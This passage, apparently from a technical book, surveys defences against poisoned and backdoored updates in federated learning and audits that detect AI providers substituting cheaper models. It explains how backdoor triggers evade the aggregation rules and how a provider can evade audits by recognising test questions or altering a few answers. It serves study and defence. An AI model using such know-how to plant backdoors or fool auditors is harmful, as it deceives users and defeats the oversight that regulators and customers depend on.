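If the fifth hospital sends 10, the mean of the five updates is 2.8, but their median is still 1.0. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies two rules that resist extreme values in this way. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the proposed changes to each weight. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the proposed changes to each weight from each end, highest and lowest, and averages the rest. In this example, dropping one value from each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.03.

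Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, picks one participant's whole update. With *n* participants, of whom at most *f* cheat, the server gives each update *V*ᵢ the score

*s*(*i*) = Σ ‖*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ‖²

where the sum covers only the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to *V*ᵢ. The update with the lowest score wins. In the example, *n* is 5 and *f* is 1, so each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The updates of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, both updates of 1.0 score 0.01, and the update of 10 scores about 160, so Krum picks 1.0. It ignores distant neighbours because a few extreme updates could otherwise make another false one look central.

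Krum's guarantee requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2. Five hospitals can therefore tolerate one cheat, and ten can tolerate three.

These rules discard honest work too. Cao and colleagues trained a model on the CIFAR-10 pictures with no cheats. It misclassified 16% of test pictures with ordinary averaging, 24% with the trimmed mean, 25% with the median and 54% with Krum. A variant called Multi-Krum discards less honest work by averaging several of the updates with the lowest scores. Engineers often preferred it to Krum, but *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) was the first to prove that it was robust.

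A more careful cheat would send 1.15 instead of 10. That value looks normal beside 0.9 and 1.1, so no rule could safely reject it. But the harm is also small, since the mean rises only from 1.0 to 1.03 and the median stays at 1.0.

Small pushes in the same direction can still add up over many rounds. Yin and colleagues worked out how much harm is unavoidable when *m* participants hold *n* records each and a share *α* of them cheat. For a well-behaved class of learning problems, no method can guarantee an error much below

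(1/√*n*) × (*α* + 1/√*m*)

The trimmed mean comes close to this limit, and so does the median if each participant has enough records. With 100 participants, the term in brackets is 0.1 if nobody cheats and 0.2 if a tenth of them do. With 10,000 participants, the same share of cheaters raises it from 0.01 to 0.11. Recruiting more participants therefore helps little if the share of cheaters stays the same, but more records per participant reduce both parts of the error.

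### Honest participants with unusual patients

These proofs assume that all honest participants draw their records from the same population, but real hospitals serve different populations. Suppose the fifth hospital treats children and honestly proposes a change of 3.0. That change barely affects the median, the trimmed mean drops it and Krum never selects it, so the joint model learns little about children.

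Taking the median can discard every hospital's contribution when all of them are unusual, even if nobody cheats. If three specialist hospitals each propose changing a different one of three weights by 1 and leaving the other two alone, the median change for every weight is 0, so the model learns nothing from any of them.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in 2,040 combinations. In one group of tests, participants trained a model to read handwritten digits while cheats tried to ruin it. The participants had either the same mix of digits or different mixes.

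| Rule | Average accuracy, same mix | Average accuracy, different mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 71% | 47% |
| Median | 92% | 52% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% |
| Krum | 70% | 46% |

The averages appear to include one run without an attack, so accuracy under attack was probably a little lower. The median worked well when participants had similar data but was hardly better than the ordinary mean when their data differed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are "almost no robust defense methods" for participants with different data.

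The best rule also depends on the attack. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports that Krum produced a model with 5% accuracy under one attack, but the most accurate model of all, at 84%, under another attack and on different images. Cheating participants who coordinate their updates have defeated several of these rules.

The same paper proposes remote attestation, in which a participant's computer gives the server evidence about the software it is running. Attestation would not penalise a children's hospital for having unusual patients. But evidence about software does not by itself show that the patient records are true.

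### When privacy protection hides tampering

The server must see every participant's update to calculate a median or a Krum score. Many systems prevent this because an update can reveal something about the records used to compute it. They use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual updates.

In a common version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and 10, and their secret numbers are 37, 12 and 50. The server might receive

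- 1.0 + 37 − 12 = 26.0
- 1.1 − 37 + 50 = 14.1
- 10 + 12 − 50 = −28.0

The secret numbers cancel out, so the total is 12.1, the same as without them. That total may seem surprisingly high, but the server cannot identify which hospital sent the 10 or calculate the median.

Under another method, local differential privacy, participants add random noise to their updates before sending them, so a false update can pass as a noisy honest one. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) reports attacks that followed the privacy rules, escaped detection and made the joint model much less accurate.

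A group of hospitals therefore has to choose whether to let the server inspect their updates, unless the group looks for tampering elsewhere.

### Voting on each new model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed testing the joint model instead. Every participant receives that model anyway, so the test works with secure aggregation. It also draws on something a cheat lacks, which is the other participants' private records. Each round adds these steps:

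1. The server combines the updates and picks ten participants at random as voters.
2. It sends them the new model and a series of recent models that earlier voters accepted.
3. Each voter runs the models on its own records. For every category, it counts how often each model misses a member of the category and how often it wrongly puts something else there.
4. The voter compares the latest change in these errors with earlier changes, and objects if the latest one stands out.
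5. If enough voters object, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

In one experiment, a cheating participant tried to make a model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the voters had such pictures, but planting a backdoor tends to disturb a model's other answers about one or two categories, and the voters could notice that disturbance.

The voters caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of handwritten characters when they had 20 earlier changes for comparison and five objections were needed to reject a model. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of good models on CIFAR-10 and none on the characters. A server that tested the CIFAR-10 models alone, on its own data, wrongly rejected 11% to 19%. Each setting had about 15 attacks, so the true miss rate could be about 20% even where the voters caught every attack. With only ten earlier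 changes, the voters missed every attack on the handwritten characters.

Andreina and colleagues also tested a cheating participant who knew about the vote and adjusted the false update until the model passed the test on the participant's own data. The voters missed 11% of these attacks in one of three settings and none in the other two, while a server that tested the model alone missed a third of them in two settings. The cheating participant can make the model behave well on its own records but has to guess how the model will behave on other participants' records.

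Voters can also lie. Andreina and colleagues found that up to half of the honest voters might fail to notice an attack, and estimated that a panel of ten could tolerate three liars. If four objections are enough to reject a model, three liars can reject a good one only if an honest voter also objects by mistake.

Random selection can still put four or more dishonest participants on a panel. If 10 of 100 participants are dishonest, a panel of ten will include at least four of them in about 0.8% of rounds. If 30 are dishonest, this will happen in about 35% of rounds.

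The vote shows that something went wrong in a round but not who caused it, since the updates stay hidden. The voters also judge the model against its recent past. The experiments used attacks that tried to plant a whole backdoor in a single round, which changes the model suddenly, but a cheat who changed it slowly might shift what the voters regard as normal.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

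Cao and colleagues took a different approach in 2020 with FLTrust, which gives the server a small data set of its own, typically 100 examples that people have checked by hand. In each round the server trains the current model on these examples and obtains its own update, *g*₀. It then judges every participant's update by how closely its direction matches that of *g*₀. If the angle between them is *θ*ᵢ, the trust score is

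*T*ᵢ = max(0, cos *θ*ᵢ)

An update that points in the same direction as the server's update, *g*₀, gets a trust score of 1, and one at a right angle or beyond gets 0. The server rescales each update to the length of *g*₀ so that no participant gains influence by sending a very large one. It then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

In an example model with only two weights, the server's update is (1, 0). Two honest hospitals send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and a cheat sends (−10, 0). Their trust scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The combined update is (0.71, 0), in the same direction as the server's. An ordinary average would have been (−2.87, −0.07), which points in almost exactly the opposite direction.

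One of the six data sets in the experiments contained tissue images from patients with bowel cancer, and the model had to sort these images into eight types. Eight of the 40 simulated participants cheated.

| Rule | Errors without an attack | Errors under the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 10% | 64% |
| Median | 11% | 47% |
| Trimmed mean | 10% | 55% |
| Krum | 24% | 95% |
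| FLTrust | 10% | 14% |

The most damaging attack differed from rule to rule, and one of the attacks tested was designed specifically against FLTrust. FLTrust can also withstand more cheating participants because the server doesn't rely on a majority of participants. Depending on the data set, it still worked well when 40% to 60% of participants used the attack designed against it.

Participants can still improve a model when the server has 100 good examples of its own. On one set of handwritten digits, a model trained only on the server's examples had a 21% error rate, compared with 5% for FLTrust when there was no attack.

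The trusted examples have to resemble the participants' data. When 40% of the trusted images showed the same tissue type, FLTrust's error rate stayed at or below 15% under every attack. When 60% did, one attack raised it to 89%. Honest updates from a children's hospital, for example, could score low if the server's examples all came from adults.

Whoever chooses the trusted examples gains power over the result. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons those examples. They suggest that a company have its own employees create them, which protects against outsiders but not against the company itself.

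Later tests have mostly supported the use of trusted data. In the digit-reading tests by Zhang and colleagues, FLTrust averaged 95% accuracy when participants had the same mix of digits and 88% when they had different mixes, far above the other four rules. However, the server's examples came from the same population as the participants' data, which favours FLTrust. *GuardFed* (2025) also describes rules that test updates on clean data as more resilient than purely statistical ones.

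*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy promise of federated learning. The objection is strong if the data are patients' records, and weaker if volunteers or employees can create the examples. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one trusted participant could temporarily act as the server and use its own records. The group would then need to agree on whom to trust. FLTrust also requires the server to inspect each update separately, so it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

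### Backdoors in recent tests

Users soon notice when a model has been ruined, because it is often wrong. Dao and colleagues tested backdoors, which are less visible. In their tests, a tenth of the participants cheated, and participants had different mixes of data. The table shows how often the finished CIFAR-10 model gave the attacker's answer when the trigger was present.

| Rule | Simple trigger, small changes over many rounds | Simple trigger, large changes in one round | Optimised trigger, small changes over many rounds |
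|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 58% | 99% | 100% |
| Median | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 1% | 100% |
| Krum | 5% | 76% | 100% |

The trimmed mean removed large changes but not small ones, against which it did worse than no defence. Krum was instead weak against large changes, because the large false updates resembled one another more closely than the honest ones did.

No rule stopped the optimised trigger, a pattern that the attacker had adjusted to exploit the model. This was partly due to the model rather than the rules, because optimised triggers already worked on the model up to 60% of the time before anyone had sent a false update. In this they were much like the "natural" trojans that arise without an attacker.

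Dao and colleagues also measured how well six checks identified the false updates. Multi-Krum did best. It caught about 83% of them, and about 83% of its flags were correct. The two figures match because the researchers gave it the number of cheats in each round, which a real server would not know. Another check caught between 67% and 100% of the false updates, but only 11% to 14% of its flags were correct, so it mostly excluded honest participants. The optimised trigger still worked every time even when 82% of the false updates were caught.

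Neither Dao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested BaFFLe, so their results do not show whether its voters would notice a backdoor introduced in small steps. Comparing published figures is not a good substitute for testing it, because researchers use different data, attacks and measures, as Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. Dao and colleagues also found programming errors in published attacks, and one attack became much weaker once they corrected its code.

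All of these defences depend on an honest server. In BaFFLe, the server chooses the voters and counts their votes, and in FLTrust it supplies the trusted examples. Raj P V and colleagues note that a malicious server can alter the joint model directly. The hospitals could compare hashes of the models they receive, which would expose a server that sends different versions to different hospitals. This check would miss a server that sends the same altered model to all of them, because the hashes would match.

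## Testing whether a provider serves the model it claims

Hospitals that train a model together can each hash their copy of it, but someone who uses a model through a remote service receives only its answers and can't hash it. If a pharmacist pays for a model that did well in tests on drug doses, the company running the service could send some of the questions to a cheaper model and keep the savings. The pharmacist would still see the better model's name above every answer.

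Resellers, also called relays, buy access to many companies' models and sell it on. They have a strong incentive to substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer requests. A dishonest relay can also invalidate comparisons between models, since its "Claude", "Gemini" and "GPT" could all be the same cheap model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. The team tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. In 11 of these 24 cases, the model failed an identity check, and in three more, its answers differed substantially from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's service but about 37% through the resellers.

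Zhang and colleagues caution that these results do not prove fraud. Poor scores can come from an unstable service, and even an answer pattern that matches a different model is only probabilistic evidence. They also do not extend the results to the 14 resellers they did not test in depth.

### Honest differences between services

An identity test distinguishes between the null hypothesis that the claimed model produced all the answers and the alternative that another model produced at least some of them. A false alarm means accusing an honest provider of cheating its customers, so auditors usually set an acceptable false alarm rate first, often 5%, and then try to detect as many substitutions as they can.

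The null hypothesis is hard to specify because the same model can legitimately produce different answers on different services. Providers choose the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. They may also discourage repetition, add a system prompt or store the weights at lower precision to save memory. They often do not document these choices. An auditor who compares the service with a copy of the model running under other settings will find a difference and may wrongly conclude that the provider is serving a different model.

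Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, tested whether changing only the system prompt could make a model appear to be a different one. They gave each of five models three system prompts, which were a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. MET and RUT, two established tests that compare the wording of answers, wrongly reported a different model in 10 and 8 of the 15 cases, respectively. The blank space alone misled MET about three of the five models. Such changes are common. Among 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, 44% departed from the model's official message template.

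A fairer null hypothesis is that the claimed model wrote all the answers under some legitimate combination of settings. This protects honest providers but also makes dishonest ones harder to detect.

### Diverting a few requests

A provider trying to avoid detection would divert only a small share of requests to the cheaper model. If it diverts 1% at random, the chance of getting at least one diverted answer is 87% with 200 test requests (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and 99% with 460. But the auditor still has to recognise the diverted answers, and 200 requests will on average produce only two of them among 198 genuine ones.

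Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this problem. It uses only the text that an endpoint returns, but the auditor must have the weights of the claimed model, which limits it to models that anyone can download. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model over each answer and records the probability *q* that it gives to each token. The surprisal of a token is −ln *q*, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal.
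3. Each answer gets a score *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*², where *s* is a token's surprisal, *H* is the average surprisal the model would expect at that position, and *σ*² is its variance.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation for 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80, and keeps the one at which the scores of all 200 answers add up to nearly zero.
5. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

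To see what a score of 3 means, suppose that at each position in a 30-token answer, the model would pick its most likely token 90% of the time and one alternative 10% of the time. The model's own answers should contain about three alternatives. An answer with eight alternatives scores 3.04.

The fourth step accounts for legitimate differences in settings. If a provider runs the model at a higher temperature, all 200 answers become slightly more surprising, and choosing a matching temperature brings them back to normal. With a substitute model, individual answers remain surprising at any temperature.

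To decide how many odd answers are too many, the auditor runs the copy under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and simulates 2,000 honest audits for each. For each combination, the auditor finds the count that at most 5% of honest audits exceed, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. The threshold was between 5 and 8 in the four set-ups that Mei and colleagues tested.

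With a threshold of 5, the auditor needs at least six odd answers to flag an endpoint. If a provider diverts 1% of requests, the chance that it diverts six or more out of 200 is under 2%. So even if every diverted answer looked odd, the test would almost always miss diversion at this rate unless some genuine answers looked odd too. The lowest rate Mei and colleagues tried was 5%.

They tested the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. They collected 143,955 responses, including some from substitute models, and simulated audits by drawing batches from these responses. No honest endpoint triggered a false alarm in more than 6.9% of audits. One audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on a single graphics chip.

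Detection depended heavily on the substitute. This table gives detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release, hosted by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Previous release, hosted by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
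| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Across all 16 combinations of substitute and set-up, the median detection rate at 10% diversion was 99%. But API-TAIL almost entirely missed one version of an older release of the same model, which is an obvious substitute for a dishonest provider to use. The same release was much easier to detect when another company hosted it, so detection depends on how a substitute runs as well as on which model it is.

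The results also depend heavily on the list of legitimate settings. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers. Even with the full list, it flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The 6.9% excludes that endpoint, which they had set aside as a special case. They classed endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a brief check that the temperature setting worked, so some of the 26 might be cheating in ways the test cannot detect.

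### Choices of tools

The AgentProv test examines what a model does rather than how it writes. Agents often have several tools that could do the same job, and models differ in which ones they tend to choose. The auditor gives the model 20 tasks, such as sending an email when Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo tools are all available, and repeats each task 50 times.

The auditor does the same with a trusted copy of the claimed model and compares the two sets of choices using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is a general measure of how far apart two samples are. It takes the average similarity between pairs within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between pairs drawn from different samples:

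MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x′* are choices by the trusted model, *y* and *y′* are choices by the tested one, and *k* measures the similarity of two choices. In AgentProv, *k* is 1 if both are the same tool for the same task, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, for one task, the trusted model picks Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while the tested one picks them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The average of *k* is 0.54 within the trusted model's choices, 0.42 within the tested model's, and 0.39 between the two, so MMD² is 0.54 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.18. Adding the squared differences between the models' percentages gives the same result (0.3² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.18).

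Chance alone would produce some distance. To see how much, the auditor pools the two sets of choices, splits the pool at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, then repeats the split and calculation until there are 1,000 random distances. If the real distance is greater than 95% of them, the auditor flags the endpoint.

In tests on 36 downloadable models, AgentProv told apart the models in all 630 pairs and never flagged a model compared with itself. In the experiment with altered system prompts, it raised one false alarm in 15 cases (7%), compared with 67% and 53% for the two tests based on wording. With only 15 cases, its true false-alarm rate could be from almost zero to about 32%. An audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than $1.

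The test is much weaker when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. AgentProv failed to detect GPT-4o mini standing in for GPT-4o when at least half of the requests still went to GPT-4o. With a newer pair of models, it failed when at least 40% went to the genuine model. A provider that diverted one request in ten to a substitute would almost certainly pass.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

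*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints a model using moderately obscure questions that it answers the same way every time but other models often answer differently. A wrong answer is useful too, if the model reliably repeats it. Easy questions, such as the capital of France, don't help to tell leading models apart because most of them know the answer. Extremely obscure questions don't help either, because the model may guess differently each time.

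The auditor has the official service propose questions about obscure facts with numerical answers, asks each one several times under different settings, and keeps those with stable answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this left 224 questions. When asked these again, the official service gave a different answer 1.3% of the time, or about three times. Because that rate could be low by chance, the auditor assumes that the true rate could be as high as 4.4%, the 99% upper confidence bound. At that rate, 16 or more mismatches would occur less than 5% of the time, so an endpoint with 16 or more fails the test.

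Fang and colleagues tried this method on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 substitutions where the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. A later round with more models had no false alarms in 28 comparisons. Having none in 44 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. The team also ran five models with different role prompts, temperatures and added documents, and the method raised no false alarms in 30 trials.

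In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF did not reach a 95% detection rate until the provider diverted 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of the same class.

The test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on real relays, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. Seven relays sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the test flagged the cheaper version at five of them but the more expensive version at only one. This would be expected if some relays substitute models to save money, though Fang and colleagues say that independent evidence is needed to establish the cause.

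### Five simple choices

The cheapest of these tests is distributional fingerprint auditing. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. They send five such prompts 50 times each. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the model's choices with 1,000 stored choices from the official service. The test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both services behave identically.

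The auditor then combines the five *p*-values into one. The test averages tan(π(½ − *p*)) across the prompts and converts that average back into a *p*-value. The tangent is very large when *p* is close to zero, so one very revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones, which it could not do if the *p*-values were averaged directly. If one prompt gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005, far below the usual limit of 0.05.

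The auditor first spends up to $0.96 collecting the official answers, and each audit then costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For the four claimed models that Miao and colleagues examined in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. But that average covers 15 substitutes for every honest endpoint, so even if the test wrongly flagged 8% of honest endpoints, the average would fall by only half a percentage point.

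The test is also so sensitive to settings that it can flag a genuine model. It flagged the real DeepSeek model in at least 99% of audits when the model received instructions such as "answer in lowercase". It flagged the real GPT-6 Sol every time Miao and colleagues gave the model a neutral persona or a long, irrelevant context. Even minor changes led to false alarms for the real Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits.

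| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost of an audit | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | Weights of the claimed model | Under $0.16, plus computing | At most 6.9% at any of 26 endpoints | Median of 99% when 10% of requests are diverted |
| AgentProv | Trusted copy or official service; a model that uses tools | Under $1 | 0 of 36; 1 of 15 with altered prompts | 630 of 630 full substitutions; fails when about half the answers are genuine |
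| KBF | Official service | Up to $0.67, plus preparation | 0 of 44; 0 of 30 with altered settings | 155 of 155 full substitutions; needs 15–55% diversion for a 95% rate |
| Distributional fingerprints | Official service or trusted copy | Up to $0.05, plus preparation | Designed for 5%; up to 100% with altered settings | Nearly all full substitutions |

The researchers used different models and substitutes, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the difference is large at low rates of diversion, which only API-TAIL can detect with a few hundred requests. API-TAIL cannot test models with secret weights, which include most of the expensive ones.

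### Switching models in mid-conversation

All four tests use fresh requests, but many people hold long conversations with a model. The user's software resends the whole conversation with each new message, so later turns cost more. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that turns five to eight of an eight-turn conversation contained 79% of all the text sent to the model. A relay could save 52% to 61% of the bill by answering the first four turns with the genuine model and then switching to a cheaper one.

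If a provider switches models after four genuine answers, the substitute reads those answers and starts to imitate their style. A program that identifies models by their writing detected DeepSeek in place of Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written every answer, but only 72% of the time after such a switch. When the substitute was Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

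Long conversations also change how genuine models behave. When Tian asked Google's Gemma model for a random digit in a fresh conversation, it chose 3 in 94% of cases. Late in a long conversation, it chose 7 in 77% of cases. A test that compared random choices with those from fresh conversations flagged the genuine Gemma every time and the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time. This is a problem for distributional fingerprints, which rely on the same kind of question.

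In Tian's test, the auditor sends the same conversation to the official service four times and ranks the relay's reply among the four official ones by how typical it is of the claimed model. If the relay serves the claimed model, its reply has a one-in-five chance of being the least typical. One such result is weak evidence of substitution, but the chance of getting it on four turns in a row is 1 in 625. In the experiments, the test had a false alarm rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of substitutions after four turns. The 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

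### Providers that recognise an audit

An endpoint that can detect test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Tian trained a simple program to detect several common kinds of test question. It detected 98% of them and mistook 1% of real users' requests for tests. At first it detected none of the KBF questions, because they look like ordinary factual queries, but it detected 40% after seeing one example. The ordinary prompts in API-TAIL and the real conversations in Tian's own test should be even harder to detect.

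Regulators have an even harder time, because companies usually know when they are being officially audited. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found, which made scams seem rarer on the platform than they were.

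Godinot and colleagues calculated how little a provider has to change to pass an audit. They studied fairness audits of models that give yes-or-no decisions, not tests of identity, but the difficulty is the same. Suppose a regulator submits 200 loan applications from men and 200 from women, and allows a gap of 5 percentage points between their approval rates. If the model's real gap is *d*, the allowed gap is *ε* and the smaller group has *n* members, the provider must change at least

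(*d* − *ε*) × *n*

decisions. For a real gap of 6 points, that is 0.01 × 200, or two decisions out of 400.

The auditor can include check questions to which it already knows the model's normal answer, for example because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes a share *c* of its answers and fails to recognise each check question with probability *q*, the auditor will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *qc*)*ᵏ* after *k* check questions. If the provider changes two answers in 400 and *q* is 80%, the auditor has only a 2% chance of catching it with five check questions.

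Choosing the questions more cleverly may not help. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered a company that answers an audit truthfully and then switches to a different model, which must give the same answers if the auditor repeats the questions. They proved that if the company's models are flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the questions works better than picking them at random. Knowing 400 of such a model's answers does not help the auditor predict the next one. In their experiments, more flexible models were harder to audit, and modern models are very flexible.

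### The oblivious audit

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the questions from the provider. Their "oblivious audit", published in August 2026, has four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a short code computed from the table, so that it cannot change an answer later without being caught.
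3. The auditor picks 400 of the cases at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers.

The third step uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. To read the third of four answers, the auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each number. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds the results, without decrypting anything. If the answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, which is the third answer. Only the auditor can decrypt the sum, and the provider never learns which answer the auditor read.

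The provider can no longer change only the 400 answers that matter. If the 2,000 candidates are half men and half women, reducing the gap from 6 points to 5 takes ten changes. That is the same share as two changes in 400, so check questions would be no more likely to expose them. The protection comes from random sampling. If the gap among all the candidates is exactly 5 points, a random sample of 400 would show a larger gap about half the time, and the provider would fail. It has to change many more answers to pass reliably.

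Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for seven combinations of data set and protected group, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of the gap and pass with 80% probability. In data on criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute, the number of changed answers rose from 39 out of 1,389 to 156 out of 2,778. With 50 check questions, the chance of exposing the provider rose from 68% to 90%. In a set of social media posts where one group made up 8% of the data, the chance of exposure rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. These figures come from formulas, not from attempts to cheat a working system. The formula for the oblivious audit gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but a cleverer provider might need fewer.

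The method takes little computing time. Retrieving an answer took about a millisecond from a small table and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. The provider also has to process every candidate case, which in the loan example meant five times as many cases as in an ordinary audit. The larger obstacles are legal and practical. A regulator must be able to compel the provider to take part, the candidates must resemble the cases the model handles in daily use, and the auditor needs check questions that the provider cannot recognise.

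An oblivious audit would not by itself reveal model substitution. A provider could fill in the whole table with the genuine model and keep serving the cheaper one to customers, because the protocol does not link the table to the everyday service. The auditor could expose this only with check questions whose answers it had collected as a customer.

### Proofs of computation and secure hardware

An auditor can ask the provider to prove which model it runs, rather than infer this from the model's behaviour. In a cryptographic proof of computation, the provider publishes a code computed from the model's weights, much like a hash. It then sends a proof with each answer that running those exact weights on the user's question produces that answer. A "zero-knowledge" proof does this without revealing the weights. Godinot and colleagues cite a system by Franzese and colleagues (2025) that uses such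 proofs to certify a model's fairness on the data it receives in daily use. They note that such cryptographic methods offer strong guarantees but can require much extra computing.

In a less demanding approach, a checker with the same weights recomputes some of the answers. But a model produces slightly different numbers on different hardware, so an honest provider's results may not match the checker's exactly. According to Mei and colleagues, researchers have found ways to allow for this when the provider cooperates.

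Secure hardware uses a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. In this form of remote attestation, the processor hashes the program and weights it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A user can then verify the signature and compare the hash with that of the expected model. This adds less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the user has to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracted the key could forge signatures.

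Both methods need access to the provider's systems while they are answering users, and providers may refuse this to protect privacy or trade secrets. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that uses the short summary of the model's reasoning that many services show next to the answer. Before the service starts, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. The auditor can later count the secret words in any published summary. If genuine summaries of a certain length contain 40 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary with only 25 is three standard deviations too low.

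This method detected substitutions between model families and sizes with few false alarms, but became less reliable when a provider rewrote the summaries or forged the signal. It also checks only the summary, so a provider could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

### Tampering that leaves the model's identity intact

Even a perfect proof that the named model answered would not show that its answers are honest, because the proof, like a matching hash, would also be valid for a model that someone had tampered with beforehand. Tests that compare a provider with the official service also miss any change the developer makes, because an honest relay passes on the altered answers, so its answers still match the official ones.

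A test for identifying a model should be unaffected by changes to the system prompt, but a test for tampering should detect them. Whoever made Grok bring up South Africa in May 2025 changed its instructions rather than the model. Such changes usually don't affect AgentProv's results, which is its great advantage in identifying models, but it would probably have passed Grok as genuine. Distributional fingerprints react to many changes in instructions. These reactions are false alarms when an auditor only wants to know which model is answering, but they could help someone looking for tampering. A customer could avoid part of this conflict with a contract that requires the provider to disclose its system prompt and settings. The auditor would then have only one legitimate combination to allow for and would have reason to investigate any other result.

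## AI systems and outside auditors examining one another

A contract that requires a provider to disclose its system prompt is only useful if someone can check that the disclosure is true. Customers see too little of the provider's systems to do this, and the provider's own staff answer to the people who may have ordered an undisclosed change to the prompt. The checker has to be outside the provider's control, such as another AI system, a rival company or an independent auditor.

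### AI systems that watch other AI systems

In 2016, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed "AI guardians" in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. These would be a second layer of AI systems overseeing the operational ones, such as the software that drives a car. A guardian would compare an operational system's behaviour with the law and with its programmers' guidelines, and correct any departures. The operational system would not check the guardian in return, so someone who tampered with the guardian could make it approve whatever the operational system did.

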